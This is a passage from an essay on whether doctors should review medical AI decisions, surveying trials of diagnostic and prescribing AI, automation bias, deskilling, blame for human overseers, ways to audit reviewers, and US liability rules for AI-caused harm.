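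A doctor can also contribute without having the last word. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* describes a 2025 study by Nikolas Zöller and colleagues, who used a set method to combine doctors' and language models' answers to more than 2,000 written cases. According to analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups of AI models outperformed 85% of the doctors, but mixed groups did best, and when the AI failed, a human often knew the answer. Doctors evidently have knowledge that the AI lacks, even when it is more accurate overall. A doctor reviewing a single case has a harder job, because she must judge whether she knows better than the AI in that case.

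### Simulated patients and real visits

Some of the most impressive results for AI come from studies that did not test doctors working with it. AMIE, a conversational system from Google, did better than doctors in 159 simulated consultations. Medical Economics reports that physicians who judged the consultations rated AMIE favourably 97% of the time for drawing out the patient's complaint and 85% of the time for taking a medical history, compared with 50% for the doctors on both.

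A 2026 study in *Nature*, described in Topol's *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, extended the test to treatment over several visits. AMIE and 21 primary-care doctors each managed 100 cases played by actors, with three visits per case. By the third visit, AMIE's treatment plans scored 98% and the doctors' scored 81%. AMIE's instructions were also more precise. One doctor wrote only "give an antibiotic", while AMIE named the drug, the dose and the number of days, and added a reminder to check for a penicillin allergy. Everyone communicated by text, so the doctors missed much of what they would notice in person. AMIE also followed guidelines more closely, but Topol doubts that this is always an advantage, because guidelines don't account for a particular patient's fears or circumstances.

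The MIRA study, in the same journal, used real emergency cases in a simulated hospital record. The AI questioned a virtual patient, ordered tests and chose treatments. Its diagnoses were correct about ten percentage points more often than the doctors', with the largest gaps in conditions such as pancreatitis (95.2% against 78.6%). It also chose the correct procedure more often (53.5% against 38.3%). But Topol notes that the comparison involved only four board-certified doctors and eight conditions, and the cases came with unusually complete data.

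*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), a later paper on the same benchmark, gives another reason for caution. It found that nobody has published which admissions the four doctors read, so other researchers cannot compare a new system with the doctors case by case. The doctors also took each history from a virtual patient that was instructed to limit what it revealed about the emergency visit. Newer models do better than MIRA did. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 92.8% on 437 admissions, but 87.3% on 109 others that the researchers added.

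TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) presents MIRA as a co-pilot and says that ultimate responsibility will always remain with physicians. In the experiment, however, the doctors worked without MIRA and nobody reviewed its decisions, so it was not tested as a co-pilot. The results give a value for *a* in simulated emergencies but none for *c* or *w*, so a hospital can't use them to decide whether to keep a reviewer.

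The value of *a* itself may be too high, because software often does worse when people have to supply the information. In the Oxford study that Wachter cited, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave written medical scenarios to about 1,300 members of the British public. The chatbots identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the scenarios directly, but participants using them did so in fewer than 35%. Emanuel and Baker-Butler's objection may explain part of the gap, since a person in pain can answer questions that someone reading about another person's pain cannot. But patients also leave out important facts about their own illnesses, and a doctor who asks a further question or examines the patient could find information in a way that a test on written cases would not measure.

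Zeltzer and colleagues (2025), in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, came closer to ordinary practice by comparing an AI's recommendations with the doctors' final decisions in 461 real visits to a virtual urgent-care clinic. Expert reviewers rated the AI's recommendation optimal in 77% of visits and the doctor's decision optimal in 67%. They judged 2.8% of the AI's recommendations and 4.6% of the doctors' decisions potentially harmful. The doctors had access to the AI's recommendations, but nobody knows how many read them, so the study can't establish whether doctors made decisions worse by overriding the AI. The reviewers also judged the decisions from records and did not measure whether patients recovered.

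### Trials that followed patients

The strongest evidence comes from trials that randomly assign real patients or their clinicians and record what happens to the patients. The Kenyan trial that Ranji mentioned is one of the first for generative AI. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The patients saw clinical officers, who treat people without a doctor present. A tool based on GPT-4o checked the notes of 52 officers as they wrote and showed a green, yellow or red signal, while the other 51 used the same record system without the tool.

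WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports that a panel of six Kenyan family doctors judged that the officers with AI made better diagnoses and treatment plans. However, ReachMD reports that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others, while WEMU reports a 23% fall in failures. The figures may differ because one source uses raw rates and the other an adjusted estimate, but both report that the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

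The trial was too small to show whether the AI prevented treatment failures. At these rates, each group had only about 100 failures. If the AI had prevented one in ten, the groups would have differed by about ten failures, which could easily happen by chance. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful effect.

Penda Health, which runs the clinics, and OpenAI had studied the tool earlier. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that, across nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but patients again reported no significant difference in outcomes. Sofi's *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* adds that clinicians at first ignored more than 35% of the red alerts. Two patients died whose deaths the study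 judged potentially preventable if the clinicians, who had the final say, had followed the alerts.

Both Kenyan studies tested whether AI improves a clinician's work. Neither had a group of patients treated by AI alone, so they support AI-assisted care over unaided care but don't show what a clinician adds to the AI.

The Swedish breast-screening trial MASAI bears more directly on the value of review, because it reduced the number of human readers. Sweden normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. For half of the more than 100,000 women in the trial, AI scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's marks to help them. This cut the number of readings by about 44%. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 under the usual system, and false alarms barely increased.

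Interval cancers, which appear between screenings after a reassuring result, are a better measure of whether women benefited than the number of cancers found, because some tumours would never have caused trouble. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, and the researchers concluded that the AI-supported system was no worse. So for most mammograms a hospital can apparently do without the second radiologist. But a human still read every mammogram, so the trial gives no evidence about using AI alone.

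The closest thing to a test of AI acting alone involves a small task with a numerical answer, setting an insulin dose. In a 2023 randomised trial cited in the *JAMA* essay, patients with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 for patients whose doctors adjusted it, according to Medical Economics. Much of the advantage may come from software being able to adjust a dose every few days, which is more often than a clinic can see a patient. Requiring a doctor to approve each change might have removed that advantage, even if the doctor made no mistakes.

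Topol would like randomised trials with three groups of patients: one treated by AI alone, one by doctors alone and one by both. That design would measure the effect of review directly. He doesn't expect such a trial soon, because it would be hard to fund and the models are improving quickly.

### Why a better diagnosis may not help the patient

In the Kenyan trial, better decisions did not measurably improve patients' health. A diagnosis helps a patient only if it changes the treatment, the new treatment works better, the patient receives and takes it, and they would not have recovered anyway. Each condition reduces the effect. Suppose that a third of treatment failures result from a clinician's error, and that AI prevents 16% of those. The overall failure rate would then fall by about 5%, from 2.0% to about 1.9%, which is roughly one fewer failure per 1,000 patients.

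A benefit to one patient in 1,000 could still be worth a great deal, since the tool costs four cents per patient. Some benefits also take longer than 14 days to appear. WEMU describes a four-month-old boy whom Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, thought had a cold. The tool prompted her to check his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. The boy may need surgery. A trial that counted failures after two weeks might have recorded him as doing well with or without that prompt.

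The same reasoning applies to doctors who review AI. If a reviewer lowers diagnostic accuracy by two points, patients may suffer much less than one would expect from that figure, because many of the errors she adds will not change the treatment or will come to light at the next visit. Likewise, a two-point gain in accuracy may help patients very little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that most of the 140 studies it reviewed measured short-term performance on a task rather than outcomes for patients. A hospital therefore can't use accuracy figures in the argument from avoidable deaths without first showing that the errors in question cause deaths.

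### Which tasks benefit from a doctor's review

Review by a doctor has helped where there is no single right answer and the doctor can improve a draft. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, health-care professionals rated the medical validity of explanations about end-of-life care. About 85% of the AI drafts revised by doctors scored four or more, compared with 65% of explanations written by doctors alone and 53% of those written by AI alone. The doctors' changes did more good than harm, perhaps because rewriting a sentence rarely requires rejecting a correct answer. However, the scenarios were invented and came from one hospital.

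For medical images, it is probably better to divide the cases between AI and clinicians. In a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, AI assistance did not improve accuracy on average, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. The radiologists gave the AI's answers too little weight. Those who were unsure did better with help from a confident AI, but an uncertain AI made their results worse. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, whose team ran the study, proposes that AI should read the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to clinicians, who would see its advice only when they were unsure. MASAI partly divided the work in this way by sending high-risk mammograms to a second radiologist. Under Rajpurkar's proposal, no human would read some of the images, and it needs its own trial. It also depends on the AI being wrong less often when it is confident.

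Review seems most harmful where the AI is far better than the doctor at interpreting the available information. *RareLens* (2026) tested a system for rare diseases, which most doctors seldom see. The AI alone handled 21.3% of cases successfully from beginning to end, compared with 10.0% for doctors using it and 0.8% for unaided doctors. Doctors did much better with the AI than without it, but they would have succeeded about twice as often if they had simply accepted its recommendations. The AI still failed in almost four cases out of five, so these results don't show that it is ready to work alone.

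Most of the evidence on AI choosing and managing treatment alone still comes from simulations. The AMIE and MIRA results suggest that AI may do as well as doctors or better, which justifies silent trials but not removing a reviewer. The abstract of the MIRA paper, *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (2026), calls for prospective studies in real hospitals. For a decision like the one Tomás faces about his prostate tumour, there may also be no correct answer to show that an override was wrong.

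Prescription renewals should be easier to study. Most have a defensible right answer, there are many of them, and a blood test or hospital admission will often reveal a mistake. None of these studies measured how often doctors fix or introduce errors in the software's renewals, so a hospital would have to measure this itself. It would need a large sample. In the earlier example, doctors made the results of very accurate software worse by wrongly changing one correct renewal in 1,000, and a check of 1,000 renewals would find only about one such mistake.

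## Can the person who signs really oversee the system?

A hospital might keep a doctor's review of prescription renewals so that someone could answer for each decision, even if the review didn't make renewals more accurate. But the patient's family learns very little from her signature if she had too little control to stop a bad renewal.

### What control over a decision requires

Suppose the software proposes to renew the ACE inhibitor of a patient whose kidney function has worsened. To stop the renewal, the doctor needs time to look at the case before it goes through. She also needs the information in the latest and earlier blood tests, the competence to see that the old dose may now be too high, the authority to refuse it, and the freedom to refuse without a penalty.

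The penalty can be informal. If the hospital expects her to clear 120 renewals an hour and an override requires a ten-minute call to the patient, each override puts her 20 renewals behind. She has the authority to refuse, but the target discourages her from using it.

Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) apply a similar test to whole products. If a system is so complex and opaque that no clinician could assess its recommendation in a reasonable time, they regard it as replacing the clinician's decision, even if the vendor sells it as decision support. They give the example of software that plans when patients leave hospital. If a patient can barely walk but his record doesn't mention the stairs up to his flat, the software may recommend sending him home. A nurse who knows about the stairs can correct the plan, but only if she can tell that the software didn't account for them.

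An individual reviewer cannot detect some failures, however much time she has. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge the overall error rate. A doctor who signs can answer for how she handled a particular alert, but someone with access to the hospital's figures, such as its medical director, has to answer for the decision to keep using the model.

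### What doctors do when the AI is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested it on 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed that it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

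With correct suggestions, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. With wrong ones, the figure fell to 20% for the inexperienced, 25% for the moderately experienced and 46% for the very experienced. The experiment probably overstates the danger in a real clinic, because few hospitals would use a product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and no patient's care depended on the answers. It also compares wrong suggestions with right ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion.

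An eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews does make that comparison. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the typical reader found 71% of the cancers without AI and only 39% with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers using AI also looked at these cancers less often and for less time. The study was small, and the researchers chose a test set with unusually many AI errors. But the readers' position was close to that of a doctor reviewing renewals, who gets no prompt to look again if the software overlooks a kidney result.

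Experience may protect some reviewers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans, some of which the AI had falsely marked as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely marked scans unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it, while the ratings of very experienced readers didn't change. But each group made only 30 such readings, and in the mammography experiment even very experienced readers did badly.

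Warnings and training don't reliably protect clinicians from bad AI advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which clinicians followed incorrect advice about chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable. Sánchez reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those who received advice with serious errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the effect, but it didn't remove it.

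*Black Box Warning* describes two older studies that concern treatment more directly. In one, clinicians accepted a quarter of the incorrect automated diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and some patients received unnecessary drugs as a result. In the other, mistaken alerts during electronic prescribing led to more prescribing errors.

A doctor who can't tell when the AI is wrong will accept some wrong advice and reject some correct advice, so these results needn't conflict with the experiments in which doctors rejected too much correct advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice misled doctors about as much whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Having a second doctor check the first might therefore help less than a hospital hopes if the second sees the first one's answer.

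Janhonen and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which nearly half of the errors that clinicians made with AI were associated with its misleading influence, yet in interviews the clinicians denied that it had misled them. This is also a problem for accountability, because a doctor in that position might give a family an honest account of her reasoning that leaves out the main cause of the mistake.

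### Rare errors and long queues

Suppose the renewal software makes one error in 1,000 and a doctor spends 30 seconds reviewing each renewal, or 120 an hour. An error will come up about once every eight hours of reviewing. If she spends three minutes on each, which may be enough to open the blood results and compare them with last year's, she will review 20 an hour and an error will come up about once every 50 hours.

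For 100,000 renewals, the faster review takes about 830 hours. The slower one takes 5,000 hours, nearly a year's work for three doctors. The hospital therefore has a strong reason to prefer the faster review, and the doctor, who may not have seen an error for days, has little reason to resist it.

Janhonen and colleagues describe complacency as partly "learned carelessness", which time pressure and workload make worse. Checking that feels like rubber-stamping can also add to fatigue. More accurate software could make complacency worse. If it made one error in 10,000, the doctor working at the faster pace would encounter an error only once every 83 hours. She might then miss a larger share of the errors than the radiologists did in the experiments, though there would be far fewer of them.

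Vigilance also depends on how hard an answer is to check. People rely more on automation as checking gets harder, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Sánchez suggests that this may be why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can inspect the spot the software marked, but checking a diagnosis may take as much thought as making one. He presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly.

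The software's design could make checking easier. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, argue that most "decision support" gives doctors ready-made conclusions that compete with their own judgement, and that tools should help doctors reason instead. In one of their examples, two patients have identical readings at one moment, but one is recovering and the other is deteriorating. A system that uses only those readings will make the same prediction for both. Renewal software could show the last three kidney results beside the proposed dose, so the doctor could see a decline in a few seconds.

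### Answering for a prompt that comes without reasons

*Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) draws on fieldwork in British breast screening, including a trial of software that put prompts on mammograms. Two radiologists normally read each woman's images independently and decide whether to recall her for more tests. They compare the two views of the breast, use a magnifying glass and measure features with their fingers. They can defend a decision to colleagues by pointing to what they saw, and can explain it another way if a colleague doesn't understand.

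A prompt marked a feature without that kind of explanation, and the radiologist had to work out whether the feature meant anything and find reasons her colleagues would accept, which the fieldworkers call "repair". If she finds a reason in the image, the decision is properly hers, because she would have grounds for it even without the prompt. If she finds none, she must either ignore software that may have detected something she can't see or recall a woman without being able to say why. She can then only guess at the kind of interpretation the FSMB expects from doctors.

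The prompting software is old, as Procter and colleagues acknowledge, and a language model can now give reasons on request. But those reasons may not help a doctor judge the answer. Sánchez notes that explanations computed after a prediction are approximations, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. A fluent explanation could make a doctor more comfortable about signing without giving her more control.

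### Does relying on AI erode the skill needed to check it?

The best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, which Zhou (2025) reviews in detail in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

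The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Zhou notes that the patients differed before and after, and that the paper doesn't make clear how all of the later patients came to be examined without AI or report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The average number of adenomas per patient did not fall significantly, and doctors found advanced adenomas about as often as before. However, the result is more worrying because a larger share of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, so the detection rate should have risen. The researchers adjusted for this and still found a decline.

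A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors used AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it and then without it again, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
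|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before. The figures are consistent with a small loss of skill among the experienced doctors, but probably not with one as large as the Polish study estimated. The results for the inexperienced doctors are less certain because some of them performed few colonoscopies in the last phase. They may also have improved with practice.

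Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear after the AI is removed. The AI also didn't improve the experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate, so they may not have relied on it much. A longer study by Okumura and colleagues found that unassisted detection did not decline over three years, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a "reassuring signal". But doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

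If the loss of skill is real, it matters for oversight even if it is temporary. A doctor who reviews renewals every day is in the same position as the Polish doctors, because she uses the software while the hospital depends on her to notice the software's mistakes. Her skill is supposed to make it safe to rely on the software, but relying on it may reduce her skill. If the software rarely failed, the hospital might not notice her decline for years. A change in the laboratory system could then cause a run of errors when she had become less able to spot them. New doctors could be worse off, since they might never learn to set the dose unaided.

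Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the Polish study more hopefully in their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning for polyps and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this "skill reallocation" unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. This is a sensible defence of using AI, but a reviewer's main duty is to notice when the AI is wrong. In a reply printed with the letter, the Polish researchers call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials.

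### The person who absorbs the blame

A doctor who signs without real control is likely to be blamed anyway. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied how people assigned responsibility after several well-known accidents involving automated systems. Her term describes a person who takes the blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the example of airline pilots. Software controls a modern aircraft for most of a flight, but US rules make the pilots legally responsible throughout.

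In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as the safety driver. Her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, so she was on the loop. According to the police, she was streaming a television programme on her phone. The car's sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not brake in time. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had reduced each test car's crew from two people to one.

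In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The Uber safety driver had some control and deserved some blame, although an *Observer* column posted on the blog Memex places her in the moral crumple zone. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, gave her inattention as the probable cause and thought that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The board also criticised Uber for doing too little about the complacency that develops when people monitor automation. Uber had designed a job that people tend to do badly, but only the driver was convicted.

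A doctor who clicked past a kidney result could be in a similar position. An investigator who looked only at the record would see that the result was available and that the doctor approved the dose. To judge her fairly, the investigator would also have to ask how many renewals the hospital expected her to review that hour, who set that number, and what happened to doctors who fell behind.

### Can a rule requiring oversight make things worse?

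In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. As a result, he argued, the policies legitimise flawed algorithms, because they reassure the public and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed.

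His argument applies to hospitals. Suppose doctors working without software get 300 of every 100,000 renewals wrong, and a new product gets 1,000 wrong. No sensible committee would let the product act alone, but one might approve it if a doctor had to sign every renewal. If the doctor catches half of the errors and adds none, 500 remain, and patients are worse off than before. Because it counted on the doctor's oversight, the hospital has adopted a product it should have rejected.

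Defenders of oversight rules can reply that if the hospital used the software without the doctor's review, patients would face 1,000 errors instead of 500, so an imperfect reviewer is much better than none. Requiring a person to sign also gives patients someone who can stop a decision before it harms them, which a later inquiry cannot do. These are good reasons to keep the reviewer when the software is poor, but they don't answer Green's point about the committee, which approved the software because it expected the doctor's review to work.

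The better reply is to change the rule. Lawmakers who require human oversight, as the European Union does for high-risk AI, could make hospitals show how many errors their reviewers catch under normal working conditions. Green proposes something similar. Under such a rule, the committee in the example would have had to compare 500 errors with 300.

### Making oversight work

A hospital could ask the doctor to record her judgement before she sees the software's answer. She could then compare the two, and there would be a record of when she changed her mind. But this doesn't eliminate automation bias. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays before and after seeing the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). On those averages, the feedback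 would improve the group's results if the AI were right in more than about 26% of cases.

Committing first also has drawbacks. It may give up the advantage that Everett and colleagues found when doctors saw the AI's opinion first. And if a doctor works out every renewal herself, the software saves her little time. The method suits a few serious decisions better than a long queue of routine ones.

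For routine work, the hospital could send her only the cases in which the software has low confidence, as Rajpurkar proposes for medical images. Suppose the software flags 5,000 of 100,000 renewals, including 60 of the 100 errors. At three minutes each, she needs 250 hours instead of 5,000, and she meets an error about every four hours instead of every 50. She has time to check and a reason to stay alert. However, nobody reviews the other 40 errors, which are in cases where the software had high confidence. Whoever sets the threshold for flagging has accepted that risk for the patients and should answer for it, and the doctor can't fairly be blamed for cases she never saw.

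Planted errors would show how alert she is. The hospital could add one deliberately wrong renewal to every 100 and block it before it reached the pharmacy. Over 2,000 real renewals, she would meet 20 planted errors and about two real ones. If she caught only eight of the 20, the hospital would know that her review was weak before a patient was harmed, and could slow the pace or stop presenting her signature as a safeguard. The planted errors would have to resemble the software's real ones, or she might learn to recognise the tests. The mammography experiment used planted errors too, and shows that they can measure vigilance, though not that they improve it. Punishing doctors who missed planted errors would also give them a reason to override the software too often.

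Audits of real cases are slower but don't depend on the tests being realistic. Craig Joseph, a doctor at the health-care consultancy Nordic, warns against relying on the override rate, the share of recommendations that doctors reject. He writes in *Your AI did not remove human judgment. It just relocated it* that the rate doesn't show whether the doctors were right or "whether they had ninety seconds or nine". He would sample the overrides and find out what happened to the patients. The hospital should sample approvals too, because automation bias leads doctors to approve recommendations they should have rejected. If it also recorded how long each review took, an investigator could tell a careless doctor from one with an impossible workload.

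Dratsch told RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias. This partly supports Parsons and Rodman's claim that a doctor who must answer for the result weighs options differently. But however accountable she feels, she still needs the hospital to allow her enough time and the software to show her the relevant information.

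To preserve her skill, van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate audits of how well doctors perform with and without it. The Polish study suggests that working without AI on some days may not be enough. After the centres introduced AI, the date determined whether a colonoscopy was done with it, so doctors still did some unassisted, but their detection rate apparently fell. Patients examined on days without AI may also be less likely to have an adenoma found. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

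For prescription renewals, a hospital could have doctors practice on old cases. The doctor would set the dose without the software and then see the result of the patient's next blood test. This would give her the practice and feedback that approving correct renewals rarely provides, without depriving any current patient of the software's help.

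## Who answers in law when medical AI causes harm

Suppose a doctor who practises on old cases still misses a kidney result on a busy afternoon. The patient stays on his old dose of the ACE inhibitor, his potassium rises, and he dies. His family might sue the doctor, the hospital, the company that sells the renewal software, or the supplier of the language model inside it. In the United States, most of these claims fall under state law, and the details vary. The main claims are malpractice, product liability (that a defective product caused the harm) and the hospital's failure in a duty of its own.

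### If a doctor approved the renewal

To win a malpractice claim against the doctor, the family must prove that she owed the patient a duty of care, that her care was substandard, and that it caused the harm. She owed him a duty because she approved his prescription. The kidney result was in the record, and an expert witness would probably say that a careful doctor checks it before renewing an ACE inhibitor.

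Causation is harder to prove. Failing kidneys can raise potassium on their own, so the defendant's lawyer can argue that the patient would have died even on a lower dose. Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, a paper on liability rules in health care, note that France, Italy and many US states allow compensation for the loss of a chance. If the right dose would have raised the patient's chance of survival from 70% to 80%, his family could claim there for the lost ten percentage points, even though the right dose would probably not have saved him.

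The doctor may also point out that the software's advice matched her decision. Wei and colleagues think this could help rebut a charge of negligence unless the software was obviously wrong. It would help less here, because the renewal departed from ordinary practice. According to HealthExec's summary of a *JAMA* analysis by the legal scholar Nicholson Price and colleagues, doctors are most exposed to liability when a patient is harmed after they follow AI advice to give non-standard treatment or reject AI advice to give standard treatment. In both situations the court compares the doctor with her profession, not with the software.

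That comparison will change if most doctors come to rely on AI. A lawyer could then ask why a doctor did not use it. Medical Economics (2025) reports that this change is expected to come specialty by specialty, and that it could be unfair to small practices if courts treat what rich hospitals can afford as the standard for everyone.

The hospital is usually liable for the negligence of a doctor it employs, so the family can often collect from it by proving the same case. If she is an independent contractor, the family may have to show that the hospital itself was careless. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that hospitals owe patients duties to maintain adequate equipment, choose competent doctors, supervise care and enforce sound policies. A hospital that expected a doctor to approve 120 renewals an hour, or failed to connect the software to the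 laboratory, may have breached one of these duties. The family would need the hospital's internal records to prove it. They would also have to show that the doctor would have noticed the result at a slower pace.

The family would ordinarily claim that the software company's product had a defective design or inadequate warnings. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, though in 2025 a federal court in Florida let design claims against the maker of a chatbot app go forward on the basis that the app was a product. The company's better defence is to point to the doctor's role. Most states apply a "learned intermediary" rule to drugs and devices, under which a maker that properly warns the doctor need not warn the patient. The company can also argue that the doctor's failure to check was the real cause of death.

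A contract can strengthen that defence. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama in which the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The agreement affected whom the patient's family could hold liable, even though the patient would never have seen it.

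The presence of a doctor does not always protect the developer. The American Council on Science and Health (ACSH) summarises a review of 51 cases of injury involving software and a human in the loop. In one of them, *Lowe v. Cerner*, a court found a viable claim that a defective interface had misled doctors into thinking they had scheduled a medication. *Lowe* seems to differ because the software allegedly caused the doctors' mistake. A family in the renewal case could make the same argument if the screen hid the kidney result or displayed an old one as current.

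The supplier of the language model is the hardest party to hold liable. A company that sells a component is generally liable only if the component was defective or if the company took a substantial part in designing the finished product. The supplier will say that it sold a general-purpose model, that its terms warned against unsupervised medical use, and that the software company chose which blood results to give the model. The claim against the supplier would be stronger if it had helped to build the renewal system or had known but not disclosed that the model overlooked abnormal results.

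### If nobody approved it

In most of the United States, the hospital could not lawfully let the software issue the renewal. Federal law requires a licensed practitioner's order before prescription drugs are dispensed, so the hospital would need special permission of the kind Utah has given Doctronic. Without it, the family would have an easier case, because many courts treat breaking a safety statute as negligence in itself. This example assumes the hospital had permission.

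The family would then have a weak case against any individual doctor. The doctor who first prescribed the drug may have chosen the right dose at the time, and she had no chance to stop the renewal. The family might claim that the medical director chose or supervised the software carelessly, but they would first have to persuade the court that the director owed a duty to each patient whose request the software handled.

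The hospital can no longer blame an independent doctor for the decision. But if the family sues for negligence, they must still show that the hospital was careless in switching the software on or continuing to use it. Suppose a silent trial had found one wrong renewal in 1,000 from the software and three in 1,000 from the hospital's doctors, and the hospital had also audited samples and responded to complaints. A court could reasonably find that the hospital did nothing wrong, and the family would receive nothing from it. This is the responsibility gap in legal form, since the person harmed bears the loss when everyone has acted carefully.

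The company loses its most useful defences when no doctor is involved. It has no learned intermediary to warn, and an agreement that leaves the final decision to a doctor makes little sense for a product sold to work without one. The family must still prove a defect, and a low error rate would count in the company's favour.

Many courts ask whether the maker could have adopted a reasonable alternative design, and in this case the family has a good answer. A simple rule that stopped any renewal when kidney function had fallen would have been cheap and would probably have saved the patient. If the model had instead misjudged a subtle combination of age, diet and other medicines, the family's expert might not have found a design that would have avoided that error without causing others.

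The model supplier's legal position changes less. A claim against it may be stronger if it provides the complete agent, because it would then be selling the system that made the decision.

Any of these claims could fail for lack of records. The family needs to know which version of the software ran, what data it received and what it produced. A commentary in Becker's Hospital Review recommends time-stamped audit trails, version histories and records of the software's uncertainty, because neither a hospital review nor a court can establish causation without them. The commentary also recommends that a clinician make every final decision, but good records matter more when no clinician is present to remember what happened.

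### When the safest legal choice is to agree

Wei and colleagues use a simple model to argue that liability may push doctors to accept an opaque system's advice. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is right, and *L* the cost to the doctor of being fully liable. If she rejects correct advice, she pays *L*. If she accepts wrong advice, she pays a smaller amount *x*, because the AI's maker may share the blame. She pays nothing if her decision is right.

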